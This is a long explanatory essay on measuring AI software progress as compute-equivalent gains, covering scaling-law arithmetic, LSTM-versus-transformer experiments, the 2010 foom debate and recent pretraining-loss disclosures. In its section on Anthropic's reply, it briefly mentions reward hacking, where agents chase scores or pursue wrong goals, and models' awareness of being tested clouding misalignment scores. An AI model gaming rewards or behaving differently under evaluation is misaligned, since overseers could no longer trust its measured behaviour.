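The *Rosetta Stone* figures give a rough check on whether catch-up rates could apply to the frontier. After spring 2024, the best model's score rose by 0.69 units a year from compute and software combined. With k at 0.168, a software gain of 60 times a year would add 0.168 × ln(60), or 0.69 units, by itself. But training compute at the frontier also grew about 4.5-fold a year, which should have added 0.25 units. A software gain of 16 times a year would add 0.47 units, which fits the recent rate fairly well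 when added to the 0.25 from compute. On the same basis, a gain of 6 times a year fits the slower average of 0.55 units a year over the whole record. The check uses a value of k from Llama models, and reasoning models may have a different one.

Using less compute for tasks that AI can already do also doesn't enable it to do new ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that standard economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. He pooled four estimates of efficiency growth, ranging from about 1.1 to 3.2 times a year, into a rate of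 about 2.5 times a year.

Epoch AI reviewed the estimates of software progress in 2026 and found published figures from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Most of them miss much of the gain from post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. A single post-training improvement has usually had the same effect as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. The review's best guess for all of training was 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, though its writer said the guess might change from one day to the next. That range is equivalent to about one to five and a half doublings of effective compute each year.

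### Better algorithms or better data?

A gain of 10 times a year is hard to explain by algorithms alone. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer recipe would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI doubts that the many differences between the two designs are enough to explain a gain that large.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Developers used to train mainly on unfiltered web pages. Now they filter their text heavily, generate synthetic examples, and pay experts to write questions and worked answers for the tasks they want models to do. Surge AI, which sells such data, has had more than a billion dollars in revenue. Millidge also points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better.

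This argument rests on experience in the field rather than measurement. Millidge suggests an experiment that could test it by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe with the same compute, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, to see whether changing the recipe or the data matters more. Ho and colleagues' method can't separate the two effects, because cleaner text and algorithms that learn more from the same text both make each token count for more. Their fit attributed most software progress to better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result.

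Mertens and colleagues' results fit Millidge's account. After allowing for compute and release date, they found that Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft makes the Phi models, a well-known example of small models trained on synthetic data. But its advantage may also arise because that data closely resembles the questions on tests like MMLU-Pro.

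If much of the gain comes from data, the multiplier depends heavily on the test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on knowledge of obscure internet forum posts from 2008, because its training text included more of them. On such a test, Qwen3's recipe would have a compute-equivalent gain of less than 1. Few people care about that test, but the same problem arises with any useful skill that developers have not targeted.

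Epoch AI looked for this effect by calculating models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading companies report and from benchmarks that they don't. Capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months' progress, and the difference could be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but the unreported benchmarks also test skills such as reasoning and using software, which the companies were training for anyway.

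Distillation seems to affect these estimates only modestly. When Epoch put distilled models back into the *Rosetta Stone* analysis, the yearly gain was about 5 instead of 6. But companies rarely disclose distillation, so some of the models in the original analysis may have been distilled too. For example, Epoch thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from its larger model GPT-4.5.

### How progress divides between software and compute

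In several fields, progress seems to divide about evenly between using more resources and using them better. Grace's figures for chess, Go and other fields were an early sign of this. Ho and colleagues describe a contest in which researchers ran 2019 programs for solving logic problems on 1999 computers, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two pairings solved about the same number of problems. In chess, Stockfish 8 would have had a rating of about 3,000 on a 1997 home computer, while the programs of the time had ratings of about 2,500. On 2015 hardware it reached about 3,400, so software added about 500 points and hardware about 400.

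The figures for AI are similar. Tadepalli calculates from Whitfill and colleagues' estimates that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon. The same calculation gives 40% with Ho and colleagues' rate and 52% with the *Rosetta Stone* results. These are shares of growth on a logarithmic scale, where software that triples effective compute counts the same as a tripling of actual compute.

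One possible explanation is that people divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on equipment brings as much progress as the last dollar spent on research. Each kind of spending then contributes in proportion to how well it repays investment, so an even split between their contributions means that the two repay it about equally well. Nobody has a good explanation for why they should. The split also gives little guidance about what would happen if spending on compute stopped growing, because in AI spending on compute and on research have grown together for almost the whole record.

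Other studies attribute more of the progress to compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models' text prediction came from larger models and more data, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The second figure probably overstates compute's role in progress since 2023, because Mertens and colleagues compare GPT-4.5 with Meta's Llama 2 70B. They treat Llama 2 70B as the best model of their first period, although the stronger GPT-4 was already available. This comparison implies that frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, whereas growth of 4.5-fold a year would give about 20-fold.

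## When does the conversion into computing power break down?

To divide progress between software and compute, a researcher has to give each software improvement a compute equivalent, such as five times the compute. A forecaster then applies that number to models much larger than those the researcher tested, and multiplies it by the numbers for other improvements. Either step can produce a large error. Some improvements have no compute equivalent, because the old method could not match the new one with any amount of compute.

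### Gains that grow with scale

In the earlier comparison of two recipes, the gain was 5 at every size because both curves had the same slope. Suppose instead that loss falls as R^−0.05 under an old method and as R^−0.06 under a new one, where R is training compute. To keep the arithmetic simple, let one unit of compute be the amount at which the two methods do equally well. If the new method uses R, the old one needs an amount R_old that gives the same loss:

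R_old^−0.05 = R^−0.06

Solving this gives R_old = R^1.2. The compute-equivalent gain is R_old / R, or R^0.2. If developers use 100,000 times more compute, the gain becomes 10 times larger, because 100,000^0.2 is 10, even if the method stays the same.

A researcher who measured a gain of 3 on a small model would therefore underestimate the gain tenfold for a model with 100,000 times the compute. An analyst who tracked the gain each year as developers trained larger models would record steady software progress long after the single improvement that caused it.

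The *Rosetta Stone* estimates rule out this problem by assuming that better software raises only b in their formula, C = k · ln(F) + b. But better software could also raise the slope k. If k rose by a fifth, the gain would grow as F^0.2, as in the example. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility but left it for future work, since a test would need models with the latest software and very different amounts of compute.

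### The LSTM and the transformer

The most careful experiments on this question compare the transformer with the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A transformer can look directly at any earlier token.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They tuned the training settings separately for each design, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss, and fitted a power law to the best results. The remaining loss fell as R^−0.093 for the transformer and R^−0.067 for the LSTM. By the same algebra as above, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as R^0.39, so each tenfold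 increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to come within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. At the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, the gain is about 77. Ho and colleagues had given the transformer a single gain of 7.2, and their interval may have been so wide partly because the gain changes with scale.

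Later changes to the transformer, by contrast, had little effect on how steeply loss falls. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing four improvements made after 2017, and its loss fell as R^−0.089, almost as steeply as the modern one's. The choice of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, also made little difference to the slope.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement whose value depends on scale, a change in how developers divide extra compute between larger models and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into larger models, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended an equal split. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2022 formula as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. The two approaches are equally good around 10^19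 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, following the newer advice is equivalent to having 3.7 times the compute, and at 10^25 FLOP their calculation gives more than 40 times. For many models, though, outsiders don't know which advice the developer followed.

Putting the pieces together for 2023 gives a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360.

| Improvement | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic scale) |
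|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

In their smallest tests, at about 10^15 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of only 7.9-fold from all the improvements they tested. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and other changes raises this to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain, which is nearly 300 times the 76-fold figure but only 6.5 times the 3,360-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most of the software progress in Ho and colleagues' data probably came from a couple of old improvements that became more valuable as developers used more compute.

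The total gain of 3,360 is an extrapolation, however. The largest experimental runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure applies to a scale about five orders of magnitude larger. Over that range, a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

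The slopes could be wrong. Researchers spent years working out how best to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better. Several earlier studies also found that changing a model's design barely changes its exponent. But Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech modelling. The rise from 7.9 to 29 happens at or near the sizes that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so it is much better supported than any figure for 2023.

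A comparison of small models supports this. Nanochat, a recent project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes about a factor of 6 of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of about 100 for software over seven years, or a little under twofold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold. The two rates use different tests, and Byrnes's factor of 6 is a rough estimate, but one would expect a slower rate at a fixed, small scale.

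### How many improvements depend on scale?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithmic improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help both small and large models, while compute-dependent improvements help only at scale and may even harm small models. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago's XLab added three compute-independent improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured a combined gain of about a factor of 3.5. From the literature, they put the gains from compute-dependent improvements at a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

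The evidence from Josephson's team is weaker than the LSTM experiments. The team tested one model size, so they relied on published work to decide which gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention, one of the team's three compute-independent improvements, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. Part of the 3.5 is therefore a gain in chip time rather than FLOP.

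A lab that can run only small experiments might discard a method that is useful at larger scale. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem, and saw little benefit. As models grew, memory became a bottleneck, and developers adopted the method for large models such as Google's PaLM. Tom Davidson, who writes about AI takeoff, replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few labs can train at the largest scale. Josephson answered that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now runs on dozens or hundreds of top chips, a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago.

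The conversion may also break down for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks called experts, so a developer can add parameters without adding much calculation per token. Gundlach and colleagues relied on published comparisons and assumed that these models always need half as much compute as a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, to reach the same performance. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and found that this gain grows as a power of compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7 times at 10^22 FLOP. To test it, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using less than a seventh of the compute.

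The size of the effect is still uncertain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites another estimate of a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates conflict, because both have the gain rising with compute, and a gain that is already 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP cannot be only 7-fold at 10^22. In some designs, the gain may not grow at all. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, works out when adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged.

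How fast software seems to improve depends on the baseline and on whether the efficiency gain over that baseline grows with compute. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against a dense transformer, it doesn't improve at all, because the gain is always a factor of 2. If Tian and colleagues are right that this gain grows with compute, the comparison with a dense transformer also shows progress, simply because developers are spending more on compute.

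Other gains shrink with scale. Forethought cites evidence that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when there is enough of it. Nobody has cleanly measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Forethought suspects that it grows, because a small model that almost never succeeds leaves the training few successes to reinforce.

### Gains that do not multiply

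Multiplying gains is safe if researchers measure each one against the recipe that came just before it. But researchers often start from a modern recipe, remove one improvement, record how much more compute the recipe then needs, put the improvement back and remove another. Multiplying those results can give a badly wrong total.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this with the four changes they had undone in the retro transformer. Individually, a newer activation function (the formula a network applies to its signals) gave a gain of 17%, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 44%. Changing how the network rescales its signals gave a larger gain, and changing how the learning rate falls during training gave almost none. Multiplying the individual gains would predict a 3.55-fold gain, but the modern transformer's actual gain over the retro one was 1.33-fold. For the whole step from the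 LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method of calculation. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted through models of many sizes. Individual training runs give a gain of 2.7 for the same four changes, much closer to 3.55. For the whole step from the LSTM, however, individual runs give 5.9, even further from 21.7. The combined gain is therefore smaller than expected with both methods, but 1.33 is not a reliable measure of the shortfall.

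Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy to cars. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might perform worse than the original Model T, because the rest of the car does not suit that engine. This test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, when a researcher removes one part of a modern training recipe, the remaining parts are badly matched, and the measured benefit of the removed part includes the harm from that mismatch.

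Multiplying gains together can also overstate progress, because the gains may overlap. Byrnes gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, communication problems between them reduce this to 40%, until its engineers get it back to 60%. The engineers may well record a 1.5-fold software gain. But the company's real computing power has grown only as fast as its number of chips, so a forecaster who multiplies the growth in chips by 1.5 counts some of the progress twice.

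Byrnes suspects that this sort of thing lies behind Dario Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would make training about 16,000 times more efficient. Byrnes thinks that, apart from the well-tuned transformer, improvements to the learning algorithm itself since 2018 come to less than tenfold. Byrnes has never trained a language model and says that Amodei knows far more about the subject. Amodei may also have been describing only the current rate. Still, a forecaster cannot safely multiply "compute multipliers" that a company's teams find separately, on different chips and at different times.

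### When the old method never gets there

The gain G is defined by C = f(G × R), so it exists only if the old method could reach capability C with enough compute. The clearest counterexample is the hand-written Go programs in rwallace's 2010 post, subtitled *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*.

Once a rule-based Go program had applied all its rules to a position, a faster processor only made it finish sooner. Monte Carlo tree search can always use the extra time. It plays out many games, counts how often each move leads to a win, and plays more games from the moves that are doing well. Each additional game makes the counts more accurate. With this method, each doubling of compute raised a Go program's rating by a roughly constant amount, as it did in chess.

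The amount of computing power that an algorithmic gain is worth can depend on the machine and on which program has to match the other. Suppose a hand-written program plays as well as tree search does with a billion operations per move, and doesn't improve with more compute. On a machine that performs 10 million operations per move, tree search needs 100 times as much compute to match the hand-written program, so the gain from tree search is 0.01. On a machine that performs 100 billion, tree search can match it with a hundredth of the compute, so the gain is 100. But if the hand-written program has to match tree search using that whole machine, no amount of compute is enough, so the gain is infinite.

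Infinite gains, like those over Go programs with hand-written rules, are rare, because nearly every neural network, including the LSTM, improves at least a little with more compute. But a finite gain can be so large that it has no practical meaning. If Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines held up to a transformer trained with 10^25 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 5 × 10^29 FLOP to match it, far more than any training run so far has used. Nobody could check that figure, and a forecaster would learn little from it except that LSTMs are no longer a sensible choice.

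Infinite gains may also be more common in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning has a ceiling. If a better method has a higher ceiling, no amount of compute would let the older method reach a score between the two ceilings.

The other reply is to start measuring from the new method. After tree search arrived, researchers could compare later Go programs with earlier tree-search programs and get ordinary, finite gains. This works, but it changes the measured size of all earlier gains. Suppose that a new AI method gains as much from one doubling of compute as current methods gain from a thousandfold increase. Ten doublings would be about a thousandfold increase in compute measured with the new method, but the same progress would be a 10^30-fold increase in effective compute measured with the old one. A chart of effective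 compute that spans the change could correctly show either figure.

### Abilities that extra compute does not provide

Some software changes give a model a new ability but save little or no compute on tasks it could already do. Byrnes sorts the software changes in language models into five groups, and what a change is worth in compute depends on its group.

| Kind of change | Examples | What is it worth in compute? |
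|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | the transformer, mixture of experts | Less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the well-tuned transformer |
| Handling longer texts | methods that need less memory | Probably important, but Byrnes can't put a number on it |
| Fitting software to particular hardware | faster code, less precise arithmetic | A real saving in cost, but with a ceiling |
| Better data | questions written by experts, distillation | A gain of unknown size |
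| New abilities and ways of working | preference training, reasoning, images, tools | Not really an efficiency gain |

The last group includes some of the most important changes of recent years, such as preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind people prefer. This changes how the model uses what it has already learned. It needn't improve the model's prediction of ordinary text, so its compute-equivalent gain on pretraining loss could be 1 or less, even though most people would find the resulting model much more useful.

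No amount of extra training compute would let a text-only model describe a photograph, because the model cannot take images as input. A calculator's benefit for arithmetic is equivalent to some finite amount of compute, since a larger model might do the same sums correctly without one. But no amount of training will give a model today's share prices, which it can look up if it has internet access. Measured in compute, the same tool can therefore have a finite gain on one task and an infinite gain on another.

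Byrnes counts reinforcement learning among the changes that are not about efficiency, but the line between the groups isn't sharp. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that the move from conventional models to reasoning models was equivalent to about 10 times as much pretraining compute, though reasoning models use much more compute for each answer. They could make this estimate because conventional models already solved some of the same problems. It doesn't show how much compute a conventional model would have needed for harder problems that none could solve.

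Gundlach and colleagues add less visible examples to this list. Some techniques hardly reduce the number of operations but make training less likely to go wrong. Others save no operations but let developers split a model across thousands of chips, which is necessary to train the largest models.

### From ape to human

Participants in the 2010 thread argued over a much older case of a new ability that came with only a modest increase in resources. The commenter rwallace noted that brain size in the human line grew about threefold, or roughly 1.6 doublings, over the last five or six million years. The "firmware" also changed, though rwallace guessed that the change was more like a percentage than a factor of ten. Over that time, our ancestors went from almost no symbolic intelligence to language and mathematics, and went on to dominate the planet. That is a larger change than the step or two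 over chimpanzees we would expect if each doubling brought the same gain in capability.

rwallace's explanation was that chimpanzees had a missing component. They were already extraordinarily good at perception, movement, and spatial and social reasoning, but even those who had learned some sign language could not parse a sentence as well as a text adventure game on a 1980s home computer. Evolution added symbolic intelligence to an otherwise highly developed system, and the rest of the system suddenly became far more useful.

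rwallace doubted that AI could make a similar jump. Researchers had been working on every promising area of AI, so no important component was likely to stay missing for long while the others raced ahead. Engineers also copy each other's inventions, whereas dolphins could not borrow the genes for language from apes, so one group would find it hard to keep such an advantage to itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for the possibility of foom in the 2008 debate, replied in the comments. He said that chimpanzees were complete animals suited to their environment, and that some changes turned out to make them vastly more capable. He thought the claim that this was the only jump of its kind was a mere assertion, and suggested that an AI rewriting its own code might be another. He also thought rwallace had ignored that more intelligent systems are better at creating intelligence, and that computers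 might become very fast before anyone discovers the algorithms for general intelligence, which could then use all that speed at once.

rwallace answered that programs that modify their own code had existed for decades. Another commenter, XiXiDu, pointed out that nobody had offered any support for the existence of a second jump either. The commenter also doubted that the genetic change was small, since humans have some 40 to 45 million DNA bases that chimpanzees lack.

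A reader called Perplexed explained the jump differently, arguing that language allowed people to build a culture and that collective knowledge matters more than individual cleverness. rwallace agreed that this was why adding language had such a dramatic effect. Experiments comparing children with chimpanzees fit this account fairly well. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving the physical world but much better on social ones. If this is right, part of the jump came from many brains sharing what they learned, and comparing single brains will leave that part out.

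One jump can't show how common such jumps are, so this example can't settle the argument. But by explaining the jump this way, rwallace largely concedes that the conversion fails here. If chimpanzees lacked a component, symbolic intelligence, then a larger brain alone would not have let them match humans, and the threefold growth in brain size is a poor guide to the gain. A forecaster who looked only at resources would not have predicted the jump.

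The history of Go partly supports both Yudkowsky and rwallace. When tree search was introduced, it could immediately use all the speed that processors had already gained, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. But Go programs then improved steadily with each doubling of computing power, as rwallace expected. Reinforcement learning was something like a missing component for language models, though the faster progress of reasoning models is much closer to a bend in the curve than to the difference between apes and humans.

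### The case for using it anyway

Some of the people who rely most on the conversion know about these problems. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built *GATE*, an economic model in which investment buys effective compute and effective compute determines which jobs AI can do. They acknowledge that efficiency gains may differ between small and large models, and that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at producing new ones. They also note that a new design might make new tasks possible while saving hardly any compute on old ones.

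The conversion can also break down because of hardware limits. More chips can speed up calculations that run side by side, but training adjusts a model in a sequence of steps, and each step has to wait for the one before it. A developer therefore can't tell from a total of 10^28 FLOP whether the calculation can finish in a reasonable time. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that the time needed to move data could severely limit training runs above a threshold somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP.

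Erdil and colleagues still consider effective compute useful enough to build on. Scaling laws predict AI performance remarkably well from compute and a few other quantities, and the researchers think few other factors are as good for forecasting as compute adjusted for better software. They also point out that AI companies use effective compute in their own planning, including Anthropic in its 2023 policy on the risks of more powerful models. Finally, they say nobody understands how achieving existing abilities with less compute relates to gaining new ones well enough to model the two separately.

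The argument from company practice is strongest over short periods and small increases in compute. A company comparing its next model with its last one usually uses similar methods and perhaps a few times more compute, so a gain that grows as R^0.2 will hardly change. GATE typically uses an 80-year planning horizon, over which both the methods and the amount of compute could change drastically. Erdil and colleagues accept that AI could become able to automate important kinds of work earlier or later than we would predict from a single measure of effective compute.

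## How closely have frontier models followed computing power?

AI companies can best judge whether capability follows computing power, because they know how much each model used and how well it performed. They rarely publish those figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December.

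### One number for many abilities

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the company's figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In his simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses methods such as reinforcement learning to bring out abilities the model already has. For years, OpenAI has judged pretraining mainly by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. It measures this on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

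Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, we can convert each one into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | fluent conversation |
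| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | models of 2026 | over 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | a 2026 model | 47% | solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | future models | about 50% | unknown |

Pachocki finds it "stunning" how many abilities this one number, the loss, largely describes. He expects it to stay informative after today's benchmarks have saturated, as the tests from GPT-2's time did around GPT-4. But he matched abilities to losses after the abilities had appeared. He says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. From the loss curve alone, one could have predicted that models would get better, but not that they would start solving open problems at a loss of 0.76.

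Loss also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Yet OpenAI's models became much better over that time, and GPT-5 already scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, thezvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

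The two measures even changed pace in different years. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

### Anthropic's reply

As well as calling for openness, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit.

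His main evidence compares losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The model o3 had a loss only 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's but scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

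These figures show that capability can rise without better pretraining, but not that it can rise without more compute, because reinforcement learning and long chains of thought also use compute.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining have had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret. He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds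 up AI research.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure it on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Microsoft avoided this problem with MAI-2 Base by testing it on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Companies with different tokenizers would need a shared test and a measure such as bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how the text is split.

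Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. He says public estimates have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This should make forecasters wary of inferring a model's size from its price, as Todd did when he took the fivefold higher price of Claude Mythos as a sign that it was about five times larger, although Mythos may be one of the models that used 10^26 FLOP or more.

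Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies need it both for the final training run and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. So the FLOP used in a model's final run can be a poor guide to its ability, even if a company's total compute largely determines how fast its models improve.

### A sevenfold acceleration

OpenAI's pretraining loss started falling much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the company's figures for METR, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

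Scaling laws suggest that progress should slow. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the part of the loss above a fixed floor. As that part shrinks, each doubling lowers the loss by less, so steady growth in compute brings smaller improvements each year. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5 and effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The loss of a model that starts at 0.91 would fall by 0.13 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.06 in the third.

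On the same assumptions, a fall of 0.022 a year needs only about half a doubling of effective compute, while a fall of 0.156 a year needs between four and five doublings. Twelvefold growth is about three and a half doublings. By that standard, OpenAI's pretraining stands out more for being slow before 2026 than for being fast that year.

These conversions are uncertain because the 10% figure comes from general text and nobody knows the floor for code. Cutting the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 20 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5, about 80 times if it is 0.6, and almost 300 times if it is 0.65. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's drawbacks and adds that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

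### Why did the loss fall faster?

In a footnote, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests how those investments could have paid off all at once. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used its spare computing capacity for a few increasingly large training runs. The timing is plausible because about five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2,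 and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four. gw doesn't claim certainty, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. The pre-2026 rate of half a doubling a year fits this account well.

If AI did more of the work than Pachocki says, progress could continue even after a backlog of research runs out. Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, a lower loss means a better model, and better models have more clever ideas.

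Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. One possible problem is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well overall would have a loss about 5% higher per token, so 0.91 would become about 0.96. That increase equals more than two years of progress at the earlier rate, so the change could have hidden real improvement in the years before 2026. It could not have caused the bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

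The training mix is another possible problem, because adding more code to the training text will probably lower the loss on a code test by more than the loss on ordinary prose. Pachocki considers code prediction a poor measure of GPT-2's and GPT-3's general abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on. Microsoft's result is modest evidence that a loss near 0.8 doesn't depend on peculiarities of OpenAI's training data, but it provides little information about general ability.

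Each explanation implies something different about what happens next.

| Main cause of the acceleration | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Delayed research and scaling | The loss falls more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog |
| AI-assisted research | The loss keeps falling fast, perhaps faster as models improve |
| Faster growth in compute | The loss falls fast only while compute keeps growing at the higher rate |
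| Measurement artefact | The bend shrinks or disappears on other text or in bits per byte |

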